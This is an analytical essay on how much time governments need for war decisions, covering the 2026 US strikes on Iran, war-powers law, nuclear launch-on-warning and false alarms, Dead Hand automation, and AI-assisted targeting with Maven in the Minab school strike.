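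Secrecy probably limited the debate more than lack of time did. To prevent leaks, the White House kept the planning group so small that it left out the treasury and energy secretaries, who would have to handle the disruption to oil supplies. Ynet's *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026) adds that a reduced National Security Council had bypassed structured planning between departments. More time might not have changed the outcome, since Trump heard the main warnings and went ahead.

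The hours cited in later reports of near-misses measured how close the United States was to acting on its own schedule. Trump said in May that he had been "an hour away" from ordering new strikes, but Axios' *Trump held meeting on Iran war plans after pausing attack* (2026) quotes officials as saying he hadn't decided to strike. In June he called off an attack three hours before it was due, according to NBC reporting cited in Israel National News' *US was three hours from striking Iran before Trump called it off* (2026).

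### Surviving a first blow without deciding faster

Iran's leaders had plenty of warning. They had watched the build-up, and the opening strike of the June 2025 war had killed many of their commanders. They still met above ground, although they had tunnels and bunkers beneath the compound. *CIA closely watched Khamenei for months before fatal strikes in Iran* (Liptak, Treene and colleagues) cites an Israeli source who said Khamenei felt safer in daylight. They could have moved into the bunkers without making any decision about war.

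A government that fears a first blow can attack first, or it can make the blow less damaging. Let p be the chance that the enemy is about to attack, A the extra harm from being struck first instead of striking first, and C the harm from starting a war that would not otherwise have happened. Attacking first makes sense only if

pA > (1 − p)C

which is the same as p > C/(A + C). If C is three times A, the government should be more than 75% sure that an attack is coming. If it can then halve A, for instance by dispersing its forces, it should be about 86% sure. These numbers are invented, but they show why a state that can absorb a blow has less reason to act on weak evidence.

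A state can prepare for a decapitation strike by settling in advance who takes over. Iran's constitution gives the supreme leader's powers to the president, the judiciary chief and a member of the Guardian Council until an Assembly of Experts chooses a successor, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The Revolutionary Guard also names replacements several ranks deep, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence think tank. Succession can still fail if the people who must choose can't meet. The Middle East Institute's *After Khamenei, Iran enters its most uncertain transition since 1979* warned that blocked roads and insecure communications could stop the assembly from meeting. Israel bombed the assembly's headquarters in Qom, but the members had met online.

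Dispersal and delegation let the forces fight during the succession. Iran calls its version mosaic defence. Mohammad Jafari, a Revolutionary Guard commander, introduced it in 2005, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). RFE/RL reports that each of Iran's 31 provinces has its own Guard headquarters and chain of command, and CAPSS adds that each has its own missiles and drones. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said on 1 March that units were acting on "general instructions" given in advance, which is pre-authorization on a very large scale.

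The mosaic worked in the sense that Iran kept fighting. Araghchi said that in an earlier round Iran had replaced its dead commanders and begun to retaliate in under 12 hours, and that this time it was "even faster", according to Business Today's *31 autonomous war units* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War counted 20 missile barrages at Israel on the first day, along with attacks on American bases in six countries. But the barrages reportedly contained only two to four missiles each, and the institute judged the response much weaker than in June 2025. It took this weakness as a sign that the strikes on Iran's launchers and command networks were working. Isolated commanders may also have been unable to combine their fire, which would be a drawback of the mosaic itself.

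The larger drawback is the loss of central control. Iranian forces struck Oman, even though it had hosted talks in February and its foreign minister had flown to Washington the day before the war to try to delay it. Iran's foreign minister, Araghchi, blamed units that the government could not reach directly, according to The Soufan Center (2026). That may be true, but he also had a diplomatic reason to say so to a mediator.

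Modern Diplomacy's *No One Behind the Wheel* (2026) argued in March that political leaders can't steer a force towards ending a war if it is built to keep firing regardless of their direction. The ceasefire in April suggests that this was too strong. According to Lawfare (2026), Trump told Congress on 1 May that American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since 7 April, though he had a legal reason to say so. Someone in Iran could evidently get most units to stop, at least for a few weeks. A government that delegates retaliation could reduce the danger by excluding neutral countries from the target list and making the authority expire unless someone renews it. However, an enemy could then prevent retaliation by keeping the leadership silent until the authority expires.

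### What the law allows in an emergency

Legislatures need time to debate, so laws that give them a say over war often make an exception for emergencies. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 23 September 2015* confirms that in Germany the Bundestag, the federal parliament, must normally approve armed deployments abroad in advance. If danger is imminent, the government may send troops on its own authority, but it must involve the Bundestag immediately and withdraw them if it asks. The court can fully review whether the danger was imminent.

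The case concerned a 2011 rescue from Nafurah, in the Libyan desert. On 24 February two German ministries decided to fly out the staff of German companies. The foreign minister phoned the leaders of the parliamentary groups on the evening of the 25th, and the next afternoon two aircraft carrying armed soldiers collected 132 people, 22 of them German. The Greens argued that the government should have sought the Bundestag's approval afterwards. The court disagreed, because the mission had ended before the Bundestag could have voted and a vote could no longer affect it. In such cases the government only has to inform parliament promptly and explain its reasons.

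German governments have rarely needed the exception. According to SWP's *When Germany Sends Troops Abroad* (2013), the Bundestag approved more than 70 requests to deploy troops or extend a mandate between 2005 and 2013, rejected none, and decided urgent ones within a few days. It may have been quick partly because the government only asks for what it expects to get. Under the law, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2005), planning and preparation do not count as deployment, so troops can pack and move to their airfields while the members debate.

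A different rule applies when Germany itself is attacked. The Bundestag declares a state of defence with the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, and that declaration also authorizes the use of the armed forces, as Bundestag Research Services' *Parliamentary authorization of the deployment of armed forces abroad* (2025) explains. If an armed attack leaves the authorities unable to make the declaration at once, the constitution treats it as made when the attack began, so self-defence is lawful without a rushed vote.

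American law is more contested. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 recognizes an emergency power only when an enemy has attacked the United States, its territories or its armed forces, according to the text quoted by Just Security. Presidents have claimed much broader power. As Anderson explains, the executive branch asks two questions, neither about urgency: whether an operation serves important national interests, and whether its expected nature, scope and duration fall short of a war in the constitutional sense. The Resolution requires the president to notify Congress within 48 hours and to end hostilities within 60 days, or 90 in some circumstances, unless Congress authorizes them.

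*White House Submits Iran War Powers Report to Congress* (Manes, 2026) notes that Trump's report of 2 March did not explain why he had not sought authorization beforehand. Roll Call's *Hostilities with Iran terminated, Trump says in war powers letter* (2026) reports that opponents of the war forced six votes to limit it and Republicans defeated them all. When the 60-day limit ran out on 1 May, Trump told Congress that the April ceasefire had already ended the hostilities.

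Congress could have voted on whether to permit a war with Iran without knowing the date of the first strike. It authorized force against Iraq in October 2002, five months before the invasion. The best argument against a prior vote on Iran is that it would have warned Khamenei, but a vote like the one in 2002, held during the build-up of early 2026, would have revealed little about American intentions that Iran could not already infer from the two aircraft carriers.

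## Deciding on nuclear retaliation within minutes

A president who learns that nuclear missiles are on their way may have only minutes to decide whether to fire back. The deadline comes from launch on warning (also called launch under attack in US documents), the option of firing one's own missiles after sensors report an attack and before the enemy's warheads land. The flight time of the enemy's missiles imposes a real deadline, but only on the decision to fire weapons that the attack would destroy.

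### From detection to launch

Long-range missiles fired from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines within about a minute. Radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain would detect the missiles later, once they rose above the horizon. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) explains that the military requires warning from two sources that work on different physical principles, because a satellite and a radar are unlikely to make the same mistake. Analysts would also ask whether an attack made sense given the international situation.

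If the warning still looked real, the president would join an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces. The president could pick a prepared plan from a book in the "football", a case that a military aide carries, and would confirm the order with codes from a personal card. Nobody else has to agree to the order. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this sole authority to a 1948 policy, which the government reaffirmed in 2024. Land-based missiles would launch about two minutes after crews received the order and submarine missiles after about 15, and nobody could recall them after launch.

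Published estimates vary a lot on how many of the 30 minutes the president would have for the decision. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts it at two to three minutes at best. The Congressional Research Service says less than 10. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, put the limit at 10, according to The Japan Times (2017). A brief from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, gives at most 12.

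The estimates vary partly because people mean different things by a launch. The Nuclear Threat Initiative allows two minutes for land-based missiles, while *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) allows at least five for the launch sequence. The National Security Archive (2019) describes a 1975 report by the research organization RAND that counted about seven minutes from the president's decision until the missiles reached high altitude. The seven-minute figure is probably the relevant one, since a missile just above its silo is still close to the incoming explosions.

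The other reason is that Lewis counts the time needed to rule out a false alarm, which uses up much of the half hour. The two timelines below show how different assumptions about warning can produce a short or a long estimate.

| Step | Fast warning (minutes after enemy launch) | Slow warning (minutes after enemy launch) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Radars confirm it | 10 | 15 |
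| Officers have assessed it and briefed the president | 14 | 20 |
| Last moment for the order | 23 | 23 |
| Warheads arrive | 30 | 30 |
| **Time for the president to decide** | **9 minutes** | **3 minutes** |

The deadline for giving the order allows for RAND's figure of seven minutes. The slow column uses the 15 minutes of warning that the first American missile-warning radars gave in the 1960s. The other warning and briefing times are assumptions.

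Officers could give the president more time by calling earlier. A president who joined at minute 5, on the satellite warning alone, would have 18 minutes, but would spend the first several not knowing whether the radars would confirm it. More of the calls would also be false alarms. According to the Nautilus Institute's analysis of a Strategic Command instruction, American commands overseas already accept possible false warnings under their warning doctrine in exchange for time to alert forces.

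All of this assumes that the president has the codes at hand. Knight-Boyle reports that after Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the code card in them, and the FBI later recovered the card from the rubbish.

Missiles fired from submarines near the coast might arrive in half the time, or 15 minutes. Subtracting RAND's seven minutes leaves eight for everything else. If detection, assessment and briefing took seven of those, the president would have one minute. An internal history from 1968 shows that Strategic Air Command, which then controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, considered firing on warning the best answer to Soviet submarine missiles, although it would be hardest to do against that kind of attack.

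### Why the missiles would have to leave

The deadline at minute 23 applies only to weapons that are in danger, cannot move to safety and can fire in time. Chambers and colleagues find that in practice only land-based missiles in silos meet these conditions. Bombers can take off and return if the warning proves false. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, so they can wait hours or days and still retaliate. A president who lets the deadline pass therefore loses some silo missiles but can still retaliate.

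The United States may not even lose most of its silo missiles in a first strike. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of them survive. The surviving missiles would also have fewer targets, because many Russian silos would already be empty. In 1979, William Odom, an officer on the White House staff, argued that missiles launched under attack would hit empty Soviet silos and that warning systems were "just not good enough" to justify the launch.

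American governments have never wanted to depend on launching quickly, but they have kept the option. According to a critique written under President Carter and published by the National Security Archive, a president could decide within a few minutes, but policy should not force one to. Under Reagan's directive on nuclear planning, the United States would not irrevocably "rely on" launch on warning, but would leave Soviet planners unsure of what it would do. The economist Thomas Schelling had argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* in 1960 for weapons that could survive an attack and so would not have to be launched immediately.

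A country's nuclear posture, meaning which weapons it chooses, where they are and how ready they are, determines how much the short decision time matters. Russia has more reason than the United States to worry about having so little time, because more of its nuclear force is on land. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and later Russian planning as warning systems improved, and Vladimir Putin's remarks in 2018 suggested the same.

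A second problem is that an attack might kill the president or cut communications before anyone has given an order, so submarines could survive but never receive one. Decapitation has already happened in conventional war, as in Iran in 2026. The United States has a legal line of succession and airborne command posts to prepare for such an attack, but Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, warns that getting a usable decision from a successor would be very difficult. A president who doubts that the command system will survive may want to act before it fails, even if every submarine is safe.

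This second deadline can arrive earlier than the first. A submarine missile might hit Washington at minute 15, while the missiles aimed at the silos are still on their way. Better communications and a plan for what happens if the president dies would help with this, but moving warheads from silos to submarines would not. In Britain, each prime minister writes letters to the submarine commanders, who open them if the government has been destroyed.

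### Four false alarms

Launching before impact means acting on what sensors report, and they have been badly wrong at least four times.

| Date | What the warning showed | What failed | How long it lasted | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, United States | A large Soviet missile attack | A test scenario was running on the live warning system | About 6 minutes | Satellites and radars showed no attack |
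| 3 June 1980, United States | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles | A faulty computer chip | A few minutes | The numbers made little sense, and the sensors showed nothing |
| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Five American missiles | A satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for launches | About 20 minutes until the crew could be certain | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction |
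| 25 January 1995, Russia | A possible submarine missile near Norway | Notice of a research rocket had not reached the radar crews | About 8 minutes | Tracking showed the rocket heading away from Russia |

The durations are approximate, and accounts differ on when each alarm ended. The 1980 fault also came back three days later.

Chambers and colleagues stress that no false missile warning reached the point of a presidential decision. One warning in the United States may have come within about a minute of reaching the president. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other systems saw nothing. Gates connected these calls with the 1979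 alarm, but that alarm came during the working morning in Washington, so the June 1980 alarm fits better.

In 1995, a warning of what looked like an incoming missile reached Russian President Boris Yeltsin, and his nuclear briefcase was opened. Some analysts doubt that he came close to ordering a launch. The Hudson Institute mentions one occasion when a commander-in-chief opened such a briefcase because of a false warning.

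A second source of information ended three of these alarms fairly quickly. Petrov had to decide before the radars could confirm or rule out an attack. He judged the alarm false because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and because he didn't trust the new satellite system. He was right, but his first reason is weaker than it sounds, since an attack on a government's leaders might begin with only a few missiles.

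None of the four alarms came during a war between the two countries. In peacetime, asking whether an attack makes sense helps identify a false warning because the answer is nearly always no, but during a war the same question would make a false warning look more believable. The enemy could also have already damaged some of the satellites and radars.

### What the 2019 study recommends

In 2018 Congress asked for a study of how to give presidents more time to decide. Chambers and colleagues wrote it at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the government. They interviewed 33 experts and tested ideas in a workshop and two table-top exercises.

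They distinguish "highly constrained" windows, which last minutes, from "constrained" ones, which last hours or a few days. In the most likely case where a president would consider prompt nuclear use, which falls in the longer window, an enemy has already used a nuclear weapon in a regional war, say against a port in Europe, and the president wants to respond before it does so again. A president might also want to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can fire them. In a war with North Korea, for instance, there might be hours before mobile launchers disperse, or only minutes if a launch looks imminent. The two- or three-minute deadline comes from the least likely case, in which the president fires missiles before an attack can destroy them.

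The study gives four ways to relieve the pressure:

1. **Gain time.** Intelligence agencies could watch for signs that an enemy is preparing its nuclear forces, so that officials start discussing options before any launch. Better missile-warning sensors would help much less, because they can't make the missiles fly more slowly.
2. **Use the time better.** Senior advisers could practise, and a handbook prepared for each nuclear-armed enemy could set out likely decisions and the information they need. A clear visual display might also get the president up to speed sooner than a voice briefing.
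3. **Reduce the need to hurry.** This means forces and communications that can survive an attack, and conventional weapons that can destroy some of the same targets.
4. **Remove the option to launch quickly.** A government could change its policy or alter the missiles so that preparing them takes hours or days.

Chambers and colleagues support the first three and reject the fourth. They argue that the option deters because an attacker can't count on destroying the silos before the missiles leave. If both sides made their missiles slower to launch, a crisis could start a race to make them ready again, and whichever side was behind might fear a first strike. Crews would also get less practice. A secret change of policy would avoid some of these problems, but it might leak.

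The race is a good objection to altering the missiles, but a much weaker one to a policy of waiting, which leaves them ready to fire. The case for prompt launch then rests mostly on deterrence, and the study's own findings make it hard to believe that prompt launch adds much. According to the study, Russia almost certainly could not destroy enough submarines to escape major retaliation. Russian leaders might still attack in the hope that a president left with a smaller force would give in, but they would be putting their country at risk.

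The study describes many of its conclusions as subjective and notes that input from more former senior political leaders would have been welcome. War on the Rocks criticizes a US Nuclear Posture Review for asserting the danger of a surprise attack without weighing it against the danger of a mistaken launch.

### Ordering a strike that can still be cancelled

Winnefeld, a retired admiral who had commanded North American air defence, proposed "decide under attack", under which a president who received an uncertain warning could order retaliation to begin a few hours later. Submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles would carry it out. The president would cancel the order if no warheads landed, but it would stand if the president died in a real attack.

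The proposed delayed order addresses two possible disasters: a president launches on a false warning, or a president hesitates during a real attack and dies without ordering anything. Waiting without issuing an order prevents the first but makes the second more likely. Falcone and colleagues add that the delay would let officers check the warning against other sensors or confirm that warheads had landed. It would also weaken an enemy's incentive to combine a real attack with false data meant to make the president hesitate.

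The test from the earlier truck example shows why waiting is attractive. Suppose the president thinks there is a 5% chance that the warning is false. Launching at once is then right only if losing the silo missiles in a real attack would be at least about a twentieth as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. That seems very unlikely, because submarines could still retaliate. The test leaves out the benefit of deterrence, which comes before any alarm, when an enemy is deciding whether to attack.

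One objection to Winnefeld's proposal is that presidents can already wait before retaliating. The Congressional Research Service says that US plans probably include both prompt and delayed responses, and defenders of the current system argue that having both strengthens deterrence. Bombers can also already be recalled, though Winnefeld answers that they carry only a small part of the force's weapons and are rarely on alert. His proposal mainly adds an order that would remain in effect if the president died.

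The strike would go ahead by mistake if the warning were false and the president couldn't send the cancellation. Winnefeld calls this extremely unlikely, because it would require a false warning, an order, and then the loss of either the whole command system in peacetime or the president with no successor available. But these events may not be independent. Falcone and colleagues describe an enemy that fakes an attack on several systems and then cuts communications. They think other ways of sending the cancellation would remain, since no warheads would have landed. In a long conventional war, though, some of those links might already be lost.

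The delayed order would also leave the temptation to launch at once, because Winnefeld would keep that option for a president who was certain of an attack. A false warning might produce that certainty, since the 1979 display at first looked quite convincing. A stricter rule would forbid any launch order until instruments had detected nuclear explosions on the ground. It would protect better against false warnings, but more silo missiles would be lost in a real attack, and the government would give up whatever deterrence the threat to launch them quickly adds. It would still need a plan for the president's death.

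### Automating the warning or the response

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to deal with the same problem. It monitored for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory. If it found signs of one and couldn't reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer, according to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). On this account, a person still made the final decision, though people often describe Perimeter as a machine that would launch by itself.

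A system like this can give leaders more time to decide, because Soviet leaders who weren't sure of a warning could wait, knowing that somebody would retaliate if they died. The delayed American order would serve the same purpose, but the president would have chosen the specific strike, whereas Perimeter left the choice to an officer who might know very little about what had happened. Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have called for the United States to build its own dead hand.

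Another argument for automation concerns credibility rather than speed. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal, but an opponent may take it more seriously if a machine would carry it out anyway. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on British members of parliament and the general public. In their scenario, Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO countries came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down.

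The same effect might help a state deter an attack, but in the experiment an aggressor used it to keep others from helping its victim. The experiment also measured reactions to a fictional scenario, whereas a real government would have to convince its opponent that the machine existed and that nobody would switch it off. If it succeeded, it would have given up its own chance to stop the launch after a false alarm.

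Current American work mostly aims to improve the warning. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was developing software to help the Space Force discard false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude. AI might also recognize a faulty sensor, which could have helped in 1980.

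Software that is right almost every time could still raise mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose sensors have to classify 1,000 events a year and one sensor mistakes one in 1,000 of them for an attack. It will raise about one false alarm a year. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 per year, only about one alarm in 1,000 will be real. If a second, independent sensor with the same error rate has to agree, false alarms fall to about one in 1,000 years, and an alarm is about as likely to be real as false. But if one in ten of the first sensor's mistakes also fools the second, only about one alarm in 100 is real. (These numbers are invented, and they assume that neither sensor misses a real attack.)

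Combining satellite and radar data helps only if each remains a separate check on the other. A program that merges them into a single verdict could introduce the same error into both, and an operator who sees only the verdict can't detect it. Falcone and colleagues point out that there are few real missile launches to train such software on, so developers would need simulations based on intelligence that may be wrong. Operators can also trust a system's attack warning too much because it has correctly reported "no attack" for years.

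*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) noted in June that the Pentagon is, for now, giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than planning, intelligence and office work. Some nuclear work continues, including on the cybersecurity of command systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argued in September that governments understand too little about the AI already entering the intelligence and decision support around nuclear forces. It called for every nuclear-armed state to hold independent safety reviews.

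The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and their presidents discussed human control of AI again in talks in November 2026. The 2024 statement is a political commitment with no means of checking compliance. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states still have to turn the principle into operational safeguards. A president could have three minutes to approve a strike based on an AI assessment that nobody in the conference had time to check, and this would still satisfy the principle because a human made the decision.

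## Planning a campaign and choosing targets

By the time a government decides to fight, much of its target list usually exists already. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), the American list of targets in Iran probably grew over decades. A planner can nearly always take another hour to check a building on such a list, because the building will still be there. Planners have less time to check targets that can move.

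### From an objective to a strike

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes the six phases in which American forces plan strikes. Suppose the objective is to keep a strait open to shipping.

1. The commander sets the objective and gives guidance on what to target.
2. Analysts pick out places that matter to it, such as a naval base, and establish what each building there is for. Military lawyers check that each is a lawful target.
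3. Planners choose weapons and estimate the harm to civilians nearby.
4. The commander approves the targets and assigns forces to them.
5. Crews plan and carry out the strikes.
6. Analysts assess the damage and recommend whether to strike again.

Phase 2 contains two easily confused checks. Vetting assesses whether the intelligence about a building is accurate, and validation assesses whether a strike on it would be lawful and useful. If a file mislabels a school as a naval barracks, the lawyer who receives it can give advice that would be sound only for a barracks. Formal vetting is optional in American doctrine, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But Just Security points out that the doctrine also directs targeting staff to use current data and not simply accept a database label.

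Approved targets assigned to aircraft go into the air tasking order. US joint doctrine allows roughly 72 to 96 hours for the full tasking cycle, from the commander's guidance to the assessment of results. Each order normally covers 24 hours of flying, so staffs work on several at once to issue a new one every day.

For a fixed target, none of these steps normally has an outside deadline. A building that misses the cut-off for Tuesday's order can go into Wednesday's. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available, so a force with weeks to prepare has to check more than a patrol under fire does. Information about a building also goes out of date, which is a reason to check it again shortly before the strike. Albergotti reports that human reviewers would normally look at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before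 a strike.

### Targets that can leave

In dynamic targeting, officers have to complete the same checks before the target moves. They divert an aircraft that is already flying or use one that planners held in reserve. The target's movements set the deadline, but only some of the steps have to be done in that time. A commander can decide the day before that missile launchers are worth attacking, which weapons crews may use near houses, and who can approve a strike. Officers then have to determine in the last few minutes whether a particular truck is a launcher and who is standing next to it.

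Mobile launchers are the strongest case for speed at this stage of a war, because a crew can drive out of a tunnel, fire at a city, hide again and later return. But faster approval helps only if approval is the slow part. In 1991 American aircraft spent weeks hunting Iraq's Scud launchers. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned afterwards, reports that aircrews saw a launch on 42 occasions but located the launcher well enough to release weapons on only eight. It could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any launchers. The crews were already overhead with orders to attack, so quicker approval would have changed little. Drones that can watch an area all day have since made launchers easier to find, so approval probably now takes up a larger share of the time needed to find and attack one.

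Speed also matters to the opening attack as a whole. After the first explosions, an enemy will move its launchers, aircraft and commanders, so a force that can hit a thousand places on the first day leaves fewer of them to move. Iran's weak missile fire on 28 February 2026 is some evidence that this works. However, the thousand approvals only have to be complete by a certain hour, so officers can give them over the preceding weeks instead of rushing each one.

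Once the attack has begun, speed also matters for targets that can move and for fixed sites whose contents can be moved. An enemy can empty a missile depot overnight, but it can't move a dry dock. Some immovable targets are also urgent, such as a radar that endangers every aircraft flying past it. A commander can have these checked first, which still leaves many buildings that could wait a day.

### What Maven speeds up

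The main American tool for this work is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It puts satellite images, radar tracks and other intelligence on one map, suggests and ranks targets, and helps match them to weapons. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarize documents for it. Albergotti reports that Maven cuts planning from hours or days to minutes. The Pentagon's AI chief said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Briefly's *The Pentagon provided a rare inside look at Palantir's Project Maven*. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that once someone has approved a target, parts of the process can now run without people, and the software makes the remaining connections from sensor to weapon.

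Most of this saves time on finding, copying and matching information, but it doesn't make a person quicker at judging whether a building is a school. If planning a strike once took a day and now takes ten minutes, a half-hour check that nobody used to notice becomes the slowest step.

Figures from the Iran campaign show that Maven was important, but not how much of the work it did. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said it identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons. The Decoder reports that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, and that US forces hit more than 3,000 in the first days. The Pentagon's sworn declaration counted munitions sent with AI's help, not targets. None of these figures separates targets the software found from targets people had listed years before. Albergotti's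 sources say the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, so "suggested" may often have meant giving higher priority to a target already on the list.

The staff figures are weaker. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the number of users at more than 20,000 in May 2025 and roughly 80,000 since. The later figure assumes Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months is right, and it doesn't show how many users check targets. A 2024 Georgetown University study reported that about 20 people with Maven could match the output of a targeting cell of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That comparison comes from an army corps that had been testing Maven in exercises, and it measures output rather than errors. The Brennan Center, an American legal think tank, notes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

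Maven may have been least accurate in the situations where speed matters most. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that it correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved a good deal since then.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible and had used outdated intelligence.

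The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016 it was fenced off from the base, watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. Just Security notes that these changes were visible in commercial satellite images and that the school had been online for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the building as part of the base, and officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly used that label to set the coordinates.

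According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized by The Decoder, one American analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. Other staff reviewed the site several times without correcting its record. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) asked why the school had stayed on the target list and complained that the department had kept revalidating it.

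The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, when the fence and the new entrances were already there. Newer photographs might not have helped a reviewer who interpreted them to fit the military label. Albergotti similarly argues that without an older image for comparison, reviewers had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that databases available to commanders also contained a more general warning that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders went ahead anyway. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. If a large part of the target list carried such warnings, staff could not have rechecked all of it in an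 afternoon, but they could have started with the buildings closest to civilians.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to more than 175. For several weeks Iranian officials said 168 people had died, though *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) cites them for a toll of more than 175. In April the local prosecutor lowered the toll to 156, including 120 pupils and a fetus. Airwars (2026), a British group that tracks civilian deaths in war, has since identified at least 157 people by name, 123 of them children. The prosecutor's and Airwars' counts both rest on names and nearly agree, so they are probably the most accurate. *Minab schoolchildren victims of 'two dirty bombs'* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, still gave the toll as 168 in late November.

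### What more checking would have cost

The two months of planning before the attack left plenty of time to check the target list. If analysts had spent 15 minutes on each of 1,000 first-day targets, comparing an old image with a new one and searching online for the address, 25 of them could have finished in one ten-hour day. Spending an hour on each of 3,000 targets would have taken 50 analysts six such days.

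Fifteen minutes might have been enough to check this site, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Other sites would have taken longer, and trained staff are scarce. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that by 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut back an office Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to Michigan Public (2026). Checking was therefore hard to staff, and more people or a shorter target list would have helped.

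The best military argument for striking quickly is that missiles at the base beside the school might have left or been fired within hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. That threat could justify hitting the base early, but it doesn't explain hitting the school. Amnesty International (2026) found that the attack also hit 12 other structures in the adjacent compound, and US forces could have struck those while someone checked the school again.

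Even a delay on the day itself would have done little harm. The war began at 9:45 a.m. local time. Just Security puts the strike on the school between 10:00 and 10:45, but witnesses and Iranian media cited by Airwars put it at about 11:16 or 11:20. On either account, the attackers had already lost the advantage of surprise. The expected loss from delay in the earlier test was therefore close to zero, so almost any chance of catching the error would have justified waiting.

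Accounts differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school, and a surviving teacher said the second came less than a minute after the first. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target between strikes. If the teacher is right, nobody had time to do so, and the last realistic chance to save the children who survived the first missile was probably before either missile was launched.

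### How much AI contributed

Albergotti's sources blame people. They say analysts put the base on a target list long before the war, and that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake because it can search far more information about each target. Their account of the list fits the evidence, but their claim about AI is a prediction. Some targeting experts also hope AI could prevent such mistakes, and suggest automatic checks against services such as Google Maps.

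Just Security reports that officials think an AI error unlikely, but it raises the possibility that Maven adopted the old label and passed it on with "a false aura of analytical confidence". Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow, because AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people make judgements. Lawfare blames the Pentagon's practices rather than the presence of AI in the kill chain.

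These views conflict less than they appear to. The label was wrong by 2016, a year before Project Maven began, so AI did not create the error. AI may have made the error less likely to be caught if Maven ranked the site highly, or if faster planning produced more targets than reviewers could check. No published evidence shows whether either happened. A command working from paper could have made the same mistake. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly relying on an outdated map.

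The Pentagon's own findings might settle it, but they remain unpublished. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. An officer from outside Central Command reportedly submitted an initial report in April. Cohen reports that Central Command then kept the report and that leaders had not ordered the DIA's usual detailed review. One official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review and that the delay was needed to look further into failures that went back years.

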